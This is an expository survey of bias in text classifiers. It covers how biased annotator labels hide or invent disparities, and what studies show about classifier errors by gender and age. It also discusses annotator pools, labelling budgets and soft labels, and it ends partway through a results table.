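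Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can be an attack or a sign of belonging. *Policy Over Purpose*, a 2026 audit of how models moderate these slurs, places Perspective among the lower performers and finds no consistent advantage for general-purpose models over specialised moderation models. All the systems did worst on the n-word. According to *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), researchers usually attribute language models' false alarms to offensive words and have paid little attention to subtler associations.

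Hu's test shows that some language models wrongly flag many harmless statements about groups. It doesn't show that the identity words cause these errors, because, unlike Dixon and colleagues' templates, it doesn't use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name. It also doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Perfect scores from biased labels

Borkan and colleagues assume that the test labels are reliable, and point out that this is a significant assumption. Suppose that 100 posts by younger authors and 100 by older authors express distress. Annotators miss it in 20 of the younger authors' posts and 30 of the older authors', and never label distress where there is none. Measured against their labels, a classifier that copies them perfectly has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It therefore satisfies equalised odds, even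 though it misses distress in 20 posts by younger authors and 30 by older authors.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give the general formula. Let $m$ be the share of real cases that annotators miss in a group, and let $\tilde d$ and $\tilde f$ be the detection rate and false positive rate measured against their labels. The true detection rate is

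$$d = (1-m)\,\tilde d + m\,\tilde f$$

because annotators labelled a share $1-m$ of the real cases as cases, and the classifier flags those at the rate $\tilde d$. They labelled the rest harmless, and the classifier flags those at the rate $\tilde f$. If annotators also mistake a share $w$ of harmless texts for cases, the true false positive rate is

$$f = w\,\tilde d + (1-w)\,\tilde f$$

When the measured rates are the same in both groups, the true detection rates differ by

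$$|d_1 - d_2| = |\tilde d - \tilde f| \times |m_1 - m_2|$$

If the classifier in the example has a measured detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, its true detection rates are 73% for younger authors and 64.5% for older ones. The hidden gap is 8.5 points, compared with 10 for a classifier that copies the labels perfectly. So the hidden gap is larger when a classifier matches its labels more closely.

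Forcing a classifier to look fair on biased labels can also do harm. Wang, Liu and Levy flipped 30% of the women's labels in census data and none of the men's. When they required similar detection rates for both groups, the false positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men. In similar experiments, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that mislabelling a disadvantaged group's positive cases reduced fairness considerably more than including fewer examples from that group.

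### An apparent disparity that isn't real

The formula assumes that the classifier treats all texts with the same label alike, whether or not the label is right. This is a reasonable assumption for a classifier trained only on those labels. A general language model is also trained on other data and may recognise cases that the annotators missed, so the formula can make it look unfair when it isn't.

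Suppose such a model catches 90% of abuse and flags 5% of harmless posts, whether the posts are about younger or older people. The test has 200 abusive posts and 800 harmless ones about each group. The annotators label the posts about younger people correctly but miss 30% of the abuse aimed at older people, perhaps because they take it for teasing. Those 60 posts count as harmless in the test, and the model flags 54 of them.

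| Posts about | Labelled harmless | Of those, flagged | Measured false positive rate | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 800 | 40 | 5% | 5% |
| Older people | 860 | 94 | 10.9% | 5% |

The model appears to over-flag posts about older people at twice the rate. Lowering its scores for those posts to correct this would leave more real abuse online.

### Ways around biased test labels

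Self-reports from the people who wrote the texts avoid the need for annotators. They suit emotion and distress if writers report their feelings accurately and all groups are equally willing to do so. If older people admit to distress less often, self-reports will miss cases among them, as annotators do. Self-reports are of little use for toxicity, because someone who writes an insult may well call it a joke.

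Researchers can estimate how many cases a panel missed by adding a second panel, such as members of the target group or trained specialists. Suppose the first panel finds 70 cases of distress, the second finds 60, and 42 are on both lists. The first panel found 42 of the second panel's 60 cases, or 70%. If the panels miss cases independently of each other and make no false alarms, the first panel also found about 70% of all cases, so the true total is about 100. If the panels tend to miss the same cases, the overlap might be 56, and the first panel would appear to have found 93% of all cases. For example, two panels of young annotators could agree closely while both missing distress in the same older authors.

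Artificial sentences built from templates, like those Dixon and colleagues used, have labels known in advance. They are useful for finding crude reactions to single words, but real comments are more varied. Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on template sentences.

When there is no better source of labels, researchers can calculate how wrong the existing ones would have to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues developed such bounds for crime data, where an arrest stands in for an offence. Their main results assume that labels miss real cases but never invent any. If annotators missed $h$ toxic comments, then out of $N$ comments labelled harmless, of which the classifier flagged $F$,

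$$\frac{F-h}{N-h} \;\le\; \text{true false positive rate} \;\le\; \frac{F}{N-h}$$

The lower bound applies if the classifier flagged all the missed comments, and the upper bound if it flagged none. In the first table, $F = 120$ and $N = 750$ for comments that mention women. If annotators missed 50 toxic ones, the true rate is between 10% and 17%, well above the 4.7% for other comments. Assuming the labels for those other comments are correct, the gap would disappear only if annotators had missed about 89 toxic comments about women, a quarter of the real total, and the classifier had flagged every one. Calculating the bounds doesn't require assumptions about which cases annotators miss, but it does require judging what value of $h$ is plausible.

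A newer approach uses a model to look for suspicious labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, compare training labels with a model's confident predictions and count the conflicts in each group. They work with images, and their method for reducing disparities depends on correctly identifying a group with cleaner labels. With text, a model that had learned the annotators' biases would confidently predict the same wrong labels, so the comparison would miss them.

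### Too few texts by older authors

Even with perfect labels, a test set may contain too few cases from a group to measure its error rate. Suppose a distress classifier misses 80 of 400 real cases among younger authors (20%) and 9 of 30 among older ones (30%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.17$$

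or from −7 to +27 points. The data are compatible with no disparity, and also with a classifier that misses more than twice as large a share of older people. Adding younger authors hardly helps. With an unlimited number of them, the margin would still be 16 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 30 older ones.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, the researchers would need about 240 posts by older authors that express distress. If older people write 5% of a platform's posts and 1% of those express distress, a random sample would have to contain about 480,000 posts. Annotators would also have to label the posts by older authors. If they miss distress more often in these posts than in posts by younger authors, a larger sample would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not correct this bias.

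Large datasets also have too few comments about some groups to measure error rates precisely. Borkan and colleagues' version of Civil Comments has 1.8 million comments, but annotators marked only 1,291 as mentioning heterosexual people, and about 294 of those are toxic. With so few toxic comments, a false negative rate of 20% has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for comments that mention women. The margin can't be calculated for comments about older people because age was not among the identities annotators could mark.

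## Classifier errors by gender and age

The fourth premise is that classifiers make more errors for some groups of people than for others. A good test of this needs correct labels that don't come from annotators, and enough texts by each group to measure a small gap. For gender, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) meets both requirements with 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a peer-support network where users tag each post with their own mood. About 147,000 people who gave their gender as female or male wrote the posts between 2011 and 2019.

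### Moods tagged by the people who felt them

The researchers kept 16 of TalkLife's 64 mood tags, including Lonely, Furious and Excited. They also grouped the tags into five emotions (sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness) and into positive and negative sentiment, for 23 classes in all. They ran 18 classifiers on the posts: six neural networks trained for sentiment or emotion, three dictionaries that score a text by its emotional words, and nine general language models. This gave 414 combinations of classifier and class.

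Smirnov and colleagues had published their plan and significance thresholds in advance for everything except the language models. They thought it plausible that classifiers would do worse on women's posts, because training data often under-represent women, or on men's, because earlier research had found that men express emotions less and have more trouble describing them.

Since the classifiers use different lists of emotions, the researchers converted every answer to positive, negative or neutral. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an invented example, a man writes "Third Christmas with just the telly. Roast was fine though." and tags it Lonely. A classifier makes a valence error if it labels the post positive because of the word "fine". It makes a salience error if it labels the post neutral, because it detects no emotion.

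Each error rate excludes posts with the other kind of error. If a classifier labels 60 of 100 Lonely posts negative, 10 positive and 30 neutral, its valence error is 10 out of 70, or 14%, and its salience error is 30 out of 90, or 33%. Its total error is 40%.

The table gives the results for valence errors in the nine classifiers covered by the plan.

| Classes | Comparisons | Error significantly higher for men | Error significantly higher for women |
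|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative sentiment | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| 16 mood tags | 144 | 115 | 0 |

The gap between men and women was larger for salience errors, though not every classifier can output "neutral". One dictionary appeared to miss more of women's negative posts than of men's, but the difference did not meet the preset threshold.

These 207 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same posts and because the sentiment classes group the emotions, which in turn group the mood tags. The significance tests also treat every post as independent, although the average author wrote about 12 of them. This makes the p-values too small, particularly for single mood tags, but it is unlikely to have created the overall pattern, because so many people wrote the posts.

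Smirnov and colleagues tested the nine language models as an exploratory addition, and all nine made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. To protect users' privacy, they ran only open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on their own computers. They gave every model the same short prompt. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the paper doesn't establish how large the gap is in bigger models or with other prompts.

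The task was also lenient. Mistaking anger for fear did not count as an error because both are negative. Smirnov and colleagues suspect that the gap would be wider if classifiers had to name the emotion.

### An apparent difference in mood

Researchers often use such classifiers to compare how much sadness or anger two groups express. Suppose the same share $f$ of women's and men's posts are sad, and a classifier misses a share $e$ of the sad posts by women and $e + \Delta$ of those by men. It finds sadness in $f(1-e)$ of women's posts and $f(1-e-\Delta)$ of men's. Dividing the first by the second gives the amount by which women appear sadder, which Smirnov and colleagues call the bias attribution factor:

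$$\hat{k} = \frac{1-e}{1-e-\Delta} - 1$$

If the classifier misses 30% of women's sad posts and 37% of men's, then $e = 0.30$, $\Delta = 0.07$ and $\hat{k} = 0.70/0.63 - 1$, or about 11%. Women would appear about 11% sadder than men even if the two groups were equally sad.

The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag, and reached 50% in some. Averaged over classifiers, it was 23.7% for Excited, 16.6% for Furious and 15.5% for Lonely, but only 5.3% for Angry, 4.1% for Frustrated and 3.8% for Annoyed. Kinds of anger have the three lowest values but also the second-highest (Furious), so these results do not suggest that men's anger is easy to recognise in general.

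Smirnov and colleagues compare these figures with changes in mood that other researchers have measured on social media, such as a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a prime minister in Spain. They warn that a change in who is posting could explain results of this kind. This is possible, but $\hat{k}$ compares a group made up only of women with a group made up only of men. If women write a share $w_1$ of the posts in one group and $w_2$ in the other, the apparent difference is

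$$\frac{1 + \hat{k}\,w_1}{1 + \hat{k}\,w_2} - 1$$

The table applies this to the 11% example and to the highest values in the study. The second row uses the shares of posts written by women in *SocioProbe*'s source collections, which are 67% for Facebook posts by public figures and 21% for Reddit posts.

| Share of posts by women in the two groups | Apparent difference if $\hat{k}$ = 11% | Apparent difference if $\hat{k}$ = 50% |
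|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 11% | 50% |
| 67% and 21% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% and 50% | 1% | 4% |

A sudden 20% rise in a country's anxiety is therefore hard to explain by gender alone, because the gender mix of people posting would have to change enormously within days. Gender is more likely to distort comparisons between platforms.

The formula also ignores false positives. Suppose 10% of posts are sad, and the classifier wrongly labels 5% of the rest as sad, regardless of the writer's gender. It then labels 11.5% of women's posts and 10.8% of men's as sad, and the apparent difference shrinks from 11% to 6.5%. If the classifier also mislabeled women's posts as sad more often than men's, the difference would grow. The study can't show whether this happens, because all 16 mood tags express a feeling and there were no neutral posts to test.

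The error rate matters more than $\hat{k}$ for a service that looks for people in distress. In the example, the service would miss 37 of every 100 sad posts by men and 30 of every 100 by women.

### Biased readers or fewer clues

One possible explanation of the gap is that annotators misread men's posts, and classifiers trained on their labels learn to do the same. To check whether people also find men's emotions harder to recognise, Smirnov and colleagues reanalysed enISEAR, the English one of two datasets that Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) created for *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*.

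Troiano and colleagues asked crowd-workers in the United Kingdom and Ireland to complete sentences such as "I felt joy when/because ...". They collected 1,001 descriptions, 143 for each of seven emotions. Men wrote 423 of them and women wrote 578. The researchers removed the emotion word and asked five other people to choose the emotion the writer had most likely felt. All five chose correctly for 137 of the 143 descriptions of joy but only 23 of the 143 descriptions of shame, which readers often mistook for guilt.

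| Error rate of the readers | Men's descriptions | Women's descriptions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every label | 27.8% | 23.6% | 0.001 |
| Counting the majority label | 23.4% | 18.2% | 0.047 |

The second p-value is more trustworthy, because five people's labels for the same description are not independent. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in majority labels runs from just above 0 to about 10 points, so the support for the TalkLife result is fairly weak. The gap didn't arise because men wrote about harder emotions. Women wrote slightly more of the descriptions of shame and disgust, which readers found hardest. If readers had labeled both genders' descriptions of each emotion equally well, their majority labels would have been wrong slightly more often for women (about 22%) than for men (21%).

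The readers' error rates of 27.8% and 23.6% give a factor of about 6% under the same formula. This is within the range of the classifiers' averages, although choosing among seven emotions is a different task from choosing between positive and negative.

Reader bias could explain this result. But the readers didn't know who had written each description, so their beliefs about men could affect their answers only if the text revealed the writer's gender. Men may also have put less of their emotion into words, making it harder to recognize. For example, the emotion is easier to identify in "when my dog died and I couldn't stop crying" than in "when the dog went".

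The three dictionaries also reversed the sentiment of men's posts more often than women's, which suggests that readers' bias isn't the whole explanation. A dictionary is a list of words with emotional values and doesn't learn from labelled posts, so its errors can't come from annotators misreading men's posts. Men may use fewer emotional words, or words that the dictionaries lack or score wrongly.

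Thelwall (2018) reached a similar result earlier in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, which tested dictionary methods on TripAdvisor reviews of British hotels and restaurants. He concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit, and found no evidence that a separate dictionary for each gender would help.

A companion paper, *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018), reports an experiment close to the one needed to follow up the TalkLife result. Thelwall trained classifiers to predict the rating each reviewer had given, so no annotator had to interpret the text. He inferred reviewers' gender from their first names and used equal numbers of reviews at each of the five ratings. He trained some classifiers only on men's reviews, some only on women's and some on both.

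Classifiers trained on men's own ratings of men's reviews still did worse on men's reviews than on women's. This training should have removed the gap if it arose because classifiers had learned from women's writing or from outsiders' misreadings. For three-star hotels and 4,000 training reviews, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was between 0.775 and 0.78 for women's reviews and between 0.745 and 0.76 for men's, regardless of which reviews the classifier was trained on. The pattern was the same for other hotels, for restaurants and for other amounts of training data, with one small exception.

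When the amount of training data was small and fixed, training on reviews by one gender usually gave the best results for that gender. But doubling the data by adding the other gender's reviews always helped more. Hung and colleagues' Trustpilot classifier, which was also trained on reviewers' own star ratings, had a similar gap.

Thelwall's experiment shows that a classifier can do worse on men's texts even when no annotator has been outvoted, although the gap in his correlations is small and he studied hotel ratings rather than emotions. A disparity between female and male authors therefore does not prove that the first three premises are true.

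The mood tags may also contribute to the gap. If men more often choose a tag carelessly or as a joke, every classifier will appear less accurate on their posts. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 20% of posts with sincere tags and 50% of posts with careless ones, whoever wrote them. If 10% of women's tags and 20% of men's are careless, its error rate is 23% for women and 26% for men. In enISEAR, the researchers chose the emotion before participants wrote their descriptions, so mistaken tags can't explain the gap there, but careless descriptions could.

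Three experiments would help to separate these causes:

- Train classifiers on TalkLife authors' own tags, using equal numbers of posts by women and men, and test them on other posts. If the gap largely disappears, the labels or the choice of training texts probably caused it. If it remains, as it did on TripAdvisor, men's posts probably contain fewer clues, or their tags are less reliable.
- Show readers the same text with a male name, a female name or no name. Any change in their answers must come from what they believe about the author, since the words are identical.
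- Have women and men label the same posts separately. If men read other men's posts better than women do, the clues are there and some readers miss them. If both make the same number of extra mistakes on men's posts, a more balanced panel would not help.

The causes can also combine. Men could write less explicitly, and annotators could then fill the gaps with stereotypes.

### Women and men as the subject of a sentence

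An older and better-known study tested whether systems score a sentence differently when it mentions a woman instead of a man. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 English sentences built from 11 templates. A typical pair is "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Fifty teams in a competition ran their systems on the sentences without knowing what the sentences were for, producing 219 sets of scores between 0 and 1 for sentiment or for the intensity of an emotion.

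| Score | Systems | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Positive sentiment | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

About three-quarters of the systems consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender, but not always the same one. More systems scored sentences about women higher for anger, joy and positive sentiment, while more scored sentences about men higher for fear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that this partly matches the stereotype of women as more emotional.

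In the systems with a significant bias, the differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. Significance in this test depends more on how consistently the scores differ in one direction than on how large the differences are. The systems with no significant difference in the four emotions reacted more strongly to the change of a single word, with average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, but their scores were higher for women in some sentences and for men in others. Many of these systems had also done poorly on ordinary tweets. A developer who looked only for a non-significant result could therefore choose an erratic system over a better one.

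The systems differed in training data, dictionaries and design, so the competition can't show which of these caused the bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's baseline, a simple classifier trained only on the words in the competition's labelled tweets, also had a small gender bias. Some of the bias can therefore come from the tweets and their labels alone.

The result doesn't conflict with the TalkLife study, because it concerns the people mentioned in a text, not the people who wrote it. A mother or a father could write "My son feels devastated." A system could pass this test and still fail to detect the feelings men express about themselves more often than those women express about themselves.

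### Toxicity classifiers and their authors' gender

Because self-reports are of little use for toxicity, studies rely on annotators' labels or compare only how often classifiers flag each group's posts. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) examines the tweet datasets of Davidson and colleagues and of Founta and colleagues, as well as HateXplain, which also contains posts from Gab. It uses a classifier to infer writers' gender from their words.

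| Dataset | Men's posts labelled hateful | Women's posts labelled hateful | Men's posts labelled offensive | Women's posts labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 5.9% | 2.8% | 61.9% | 69.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | 6.4% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 25.0% |
| HateXplain | 33.3% | 14.8% | 23.7% | 24.6% |

The paper's abstract says that masculine posts were labelled more hateful and more offensive. The figures support the claim about hateful posts but not the one about offensive posts, because annotators labelled a larger share of women's posts offensive in all three datasets.

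Maronikolakis and colleagues trained a classifier on a sample of Davidson and colleagues' tweets, and it repeated the pattern. It labelled 3.0% of men's tweets and 1.1% of women's as hateful, and 63% of men's and 71% of women's as offensive. When they trained it on equal numbers of tweets by each gender, the shares for men and women became almost the same. The classifier treated the genders more equally because it flagged more tweets by both. The share it left unflagged fell from 34% to 25% for men and from 28% to 25% for women.

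None of these figures is an error rate. If men really posted more hate speech, a perfect classifier would flag more of their posts as hateful. Maronikolakis and colleagues also inferred gender from the text of the posts, using a classifier that was right about four times in five when it was fairly confident. If this gender classifier had learned to associate aggressive language with men, it would assign hateful posts to men regardless of who wrote them.

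Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition*, avoided that circularity by estimating gender, age and race from profile photos. They also compared error rates, measured against annotators' labels. For false positives they used the sum

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{d} |\text{FPR}_d - \text{FPR}|$$

where $\text{FPR}_d$ is the false positive rate for group $d$ and $\text{FPR}$ is the rate for everyone. With only two groups, the overall rate always lies between the two group rates, so the sum is simply the gap between them.

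On English tweets, three of the four classifiers had false positive rates that differed by about 5.5 points between women and men, and false negative rates that differed by 1.3 to 2.3 points. The fourth had gaps of less than 1 point, but it was barely better than chance at ranking hateful tweets above harmless ones, so its small gaps may simply reflect poor performance for both groups.

Huang and colleagues published the size of these gaps but not their direction. Their results are evidence that errors affected female and male authors unequally, but do not show which gender had more harmless tweets wrongly flagged.

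Binary gender categories leave out some users. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023) compared toxicity scores for tweets by users who list different pronouns in their profiles. Tweets by non-binary users scored higher, but the highest median for any group was only 0.0032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also noticed that harmless tweets with swear words often received high scores. Non-binary users who swear in a friendly way may therefore get more false positives, but the difference in scores doesn't show how many.

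### "Old" and "young" in sentiment tools

The best-known work on age concerns texts that mention it. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers, replaced the word with "young", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools popular at the time. They reported that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely overall to be scored as positive, but when they analysed each tool separately, the difference was significant for only four of the 15.

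The 66% figure measures the change in positive answers relative to neutral ones, not the change in the probability of a positive answer. If a tool scores 40% of the "old" sentences as positive, 40% as neutral and 20% as negative, applying the published figures for positive and negative answers would raise the positive share to about 54% for the "young" sentences, an increase of roughly a third.

The main estimate of 1.66 also applies to only some of the 15 tools, the dictionary tools that their makers had not validated on social media. The statistical model treats these as the baseline and has separate terms for other kinds of tool. For tools trained on labelled texts, multiplying 1.66 by 0.59 gives 0.98, or practically no difference between "old" and "young".

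Díaz and colleagues also claim that tools validated on social media were more biased, and the short version of the paper, *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2019), repeats this. Their results don't support the claim. The term for this effect is 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18), which isn't significant and, if anything, points to a smaller preference for "young". These tools gave fewer positive answers in general, but that isn't an age bias.

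Some differences in scores between the paired sentences are also reasonable. A later part of the study includes the sentence "As much as I work on acceptance of getting old ...", which would no longer be a realistic complaint if "old" were changed to "young". Bias is clearer when age should make no difference. For example, the tools rated a plain description of an old guy standing a few feet from the tide line less positively than the same description of a young guy.

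Díaz and colleagues found a subtler version of the bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them in large collections of text. Subtracting "young" from "stubborn" and adding "old" gave "obstinate", while subtracting "old" and adding "young" gave "courageous". They made older and younger versions of 500 common adjectives and put them into three sentence templates. Compared with a close synonym, the older versions had about 9% lower odds of a positive rather than neutral score, and the younger versions had about 9% higher odds.

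### Removing the tweets that mention age

In the last part of the study, Díaz and colleagues traced the bias in one classifier to its source. They retrained a simple model on the data behind a tool called Sentiment140, more than a million tweets labeled by the emoticons in them. They then removed the 13,781 tweets containing "old" or "young" and trained the model again. The table shows how positively each version scored 169 new sentences from the older bloggers.

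| Training tweets | Average probability of "positive", "young" version | Average probability of "positive", "old" version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 |
| Only those with "old" or "young" | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 |
| All except those with "old" or "young" | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 |

Removing about 1% of the tweets eliminated most of the gap. With all the tweets, the model classified 23 more "young" sentences than "old" ones as positive. After the removal, its classifications differed within only two pairs. The reduction was significant, but the remaining gap has a confidence interval from −0.038 to 0.050, so a modest bias in either direction is still possible.

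The model learned to treat "old" as negative because people used the word more often in tweets with sad emoticons, and many of those tweets may have been about old phones or the same old problems. No annotator had judged the training tweets, so more diverse annotators or a different way of combining their labels would not have changed this bias. The same is true of the word "gay" in Jigsaw's early models.

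The remedy worked because the model treats each word in a text separately. Without examples of "old", it learns no positive or negative weight for the word. Díaz and colleagues caution that the method may fail with models that take word order into account, and that it doesn't address stereotypes expressed in other words. A general language model learns about old age from many texts that never use the word "old", so there is no comparable 1% of texts to remove. None of the 15 tools was a general language model, so the study provides little evidence of how such models treat age today.

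### Older and teenage authors

A tool that scores "old" as negative doesn't necessarily make more mistakes about texts by older people. All the sentences in the first test, in both versions, came from a community of older bloggers, so the comparison varies only the text and not who wrote it. Older writers would be at a disadvantage if they mentioned age more often than others, but Díaz and colleagues didn't measure whether they do.

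Huang and colleagues compared classifier errors by users' age. On English tweets, the false positive rates of the three classifiers that worked reasonably well differed by 8 to 12 points between users who looked older than the median and those who didn't. The false negative rates differed by 4 to 6 points. These gaps are all larger than the corresponding gaps between women and men.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between age groups. The test set had about 12,500 English tweets, roughly 7,900 of them labeled harmless. If each age group wrote half of the harmless tweets and a classifier wrongly flags about 10% of them, the margin of error for the gap is a little over 1 percentage point.

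The gap has several other possible explanations. The English tweets came from two collections whose makers used different labelling rules, and the mix of age groups may have differed between them. If annotators misjudged one age group's tweets more often, the measured gap could be too large or too small. The age estimates were also rough. In a check of 50 English-language users, the software's division into younger and older matched people's judgments of the photos 86% of the time. Random errors in age usually make a real gap look smaller because they mix the two groups.

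The paper doesn't report whether younger or older users had more of their harmless tweets flagged. It also doesn't give separate results for the youngest and oldest users, for whom the question matters most. The researchers split users at the median age of 29, which put teenagers with people in their late twenties, and pensioners with people in their thirties. They excluded anyone who looked younger than 13.

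The TalkLife study on emotion compared women with men but did not compare age groups. A service that uses a classifier to find teenagers or older people in distress can't use that study, or Huang and colleagues' work on hate speech, to estimate what share of them it will miss. It would need posts by people who had reported both their mood and age, with enough distressed people in each age group.

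Detecting ageist abuse is a separate task. Díaz and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on sentences about age, most of which weren't abusive. Dixon and colleagues' templates included age words, but the hostile sentences in that set are crude. A remark such as "Someone take her car keys before she votes again" attacks an older woman without naming her age. To find out how often classifiers miss such remarks, researchers would need a collection of them, labelled by people who recognise the insult, and similar remarks about younger people for comparison.

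## Collecting and using labels differently

The people an insult targets are often the most likely to recognise it, so dataset makers can start by changing who labels the data. They can also change how a classifier learns from the labels, or use a language model to produce some of them.

### Choosing the annotators

A balanced annotator pool has equal numbers from each group, such as women and men. This stops one group from winning most votes because it is larger, but it doesn't help when few people in either group know the slur or dialect in question. A specialised pool contains only people from the group that a text concerns.

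Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested specialised annotator pools on 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. They chose two-thirds of the comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people. A recruitment company formed a pool of African American annotators, a pool of LGBTQ annotators and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool judged every comment, producing 382,500 labels. All the annotators were aged 18 to 35, so the study provides no evidence about older annotators.

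The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19% toxic. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, but the control pool's odds of labeling a comment as a threat were 29% lower than the African American pool's.

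Some of these results are less certain than they look. Hundreds of annotators gave the labels, averaging at least 380 each. The statistical test has too few degrees of freedom to have included a separate baseline for each annotator. If differences in annotators' strictness explained even 5% of the remaining variation, the margins of error would be more than four times as wide. The toxicity gap would then no longer be significant, but the gap for threats still would be.

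The pools disagreed much more on particular comments. Four of the five control annotators called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. The average ratings of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Two random panels of five would also differ by that much on some comments, but Goyal and colleagues don't report how many.

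They also trained a classifier on each pool's labels. The table compares these classifiers' AUC with Perspective's. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. HateCheck is a set of test cases for hate speech detectors.

| Classifier | Artificial sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American pool | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
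| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did best of the three on two test sets and worst on Civil Comments. Ordinary crowd-workers labelled the Civil Comments test data, so a low score could mean either that the classifier performed poorly or that the LGBTQ pool judged toxicity differently from the crowd-workers.

Labels from raters recruited from one group can also make a classifier worse for another group. The classifier trained on the African American pool's labels was less likely than the control pool's to confuse harmless sentences containing "muslim" with toxic ones, but more likely to confuse those containing "gay" and "queer". Specialised pools are therefore better suited to labelling texts about their own group than to labelling a whole dataset. Raters in these pools also have to read abuse aimed at their own group. Goyal and colleagues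 limited this by drawing only 30% of the comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6.

### More labels or more texts

The money spent on fifteen labels for each of 25,500 comments could have bought one label for each of 382,500 comments. Suppose 30% of possible annotators would call each of these comments toxic, so the majority would label it "not toxic". The table shows how often a small panel would get this wrong and how far its average label would typically be from 0.3.

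| Labels per comment | Comments | Wrong majority labels | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382,500 | 30% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 76,500 | 16% | 0.20 |
| 15 | 25,500 | 5% | 0.12 |

For training, it is usually better to spend a labelling budget on more texts than on more labels per text. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, the difference between the two classes is multiplied by $1-2e$, and $n$ comments are worth roughly $n(1-2e)^2$ correctly labelled ones. The same budget is then worth about 61,000 correctly labelled comments if each comment gets one label, 35,000 if each gets five and 21,000 if each gets fifteen. Labelling more comments also makes the training data more varied. The calculation assumes that extra texts cost nothing to find, which is untrue for rare kinds of abuse.

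Test texts, by contrast, should have more labels each, because testing requires a reliable answer for each text. One sensible division would be 282,500 training comments with a single label and 5,000 test comments with 20 labels each, the number that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos recommend for measuring polarisation. However, single labels don't show which training texts people disagree about.

### Soft labels

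A soft label keeps the distribution of votes. Four of the ten annotators called the "sweetheart" remark toxic, so its soft label is 0.4, whereas its majority-vote label is 0.

Suppose the classifier currently gives the remark a score of 0.1. Training usually reduces a quantity called cross-entropy,

$$L = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the score and $q$ the label. The adjustment to the classifier's raw output is proportional to $q - p$. With the majority label this is −0.1, so the score falls further. With the soft label it is +0.3, so the score rises, and the loss is lowest when the score reaches 0.4.

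Goyal and colleagues trained their classifiers on the share of annotators who found each comment toxic. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites work in which classifiers improved when they were also trained to predict the spread of labels, even on grammatical labelling, where opinion matters less.

Soft labels require no extra annotation if the dataset maker has kept the votes. But a website that flags scores above 0.5 still lets the "sweetheart" remark through, as the majority would. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) adds the objection that decision-makers need to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people disagree.

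### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* tests a classifier that predicts each annotator's label separately. Most of its language model is shared across annotators and trained on all the texts, but each annotator has a small final layer trained only on the texts that person labelled. For a new text, the classifier predicts every annotator's label and outputs the most common one.

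The researchers tried this on the Gab posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the majority considered hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
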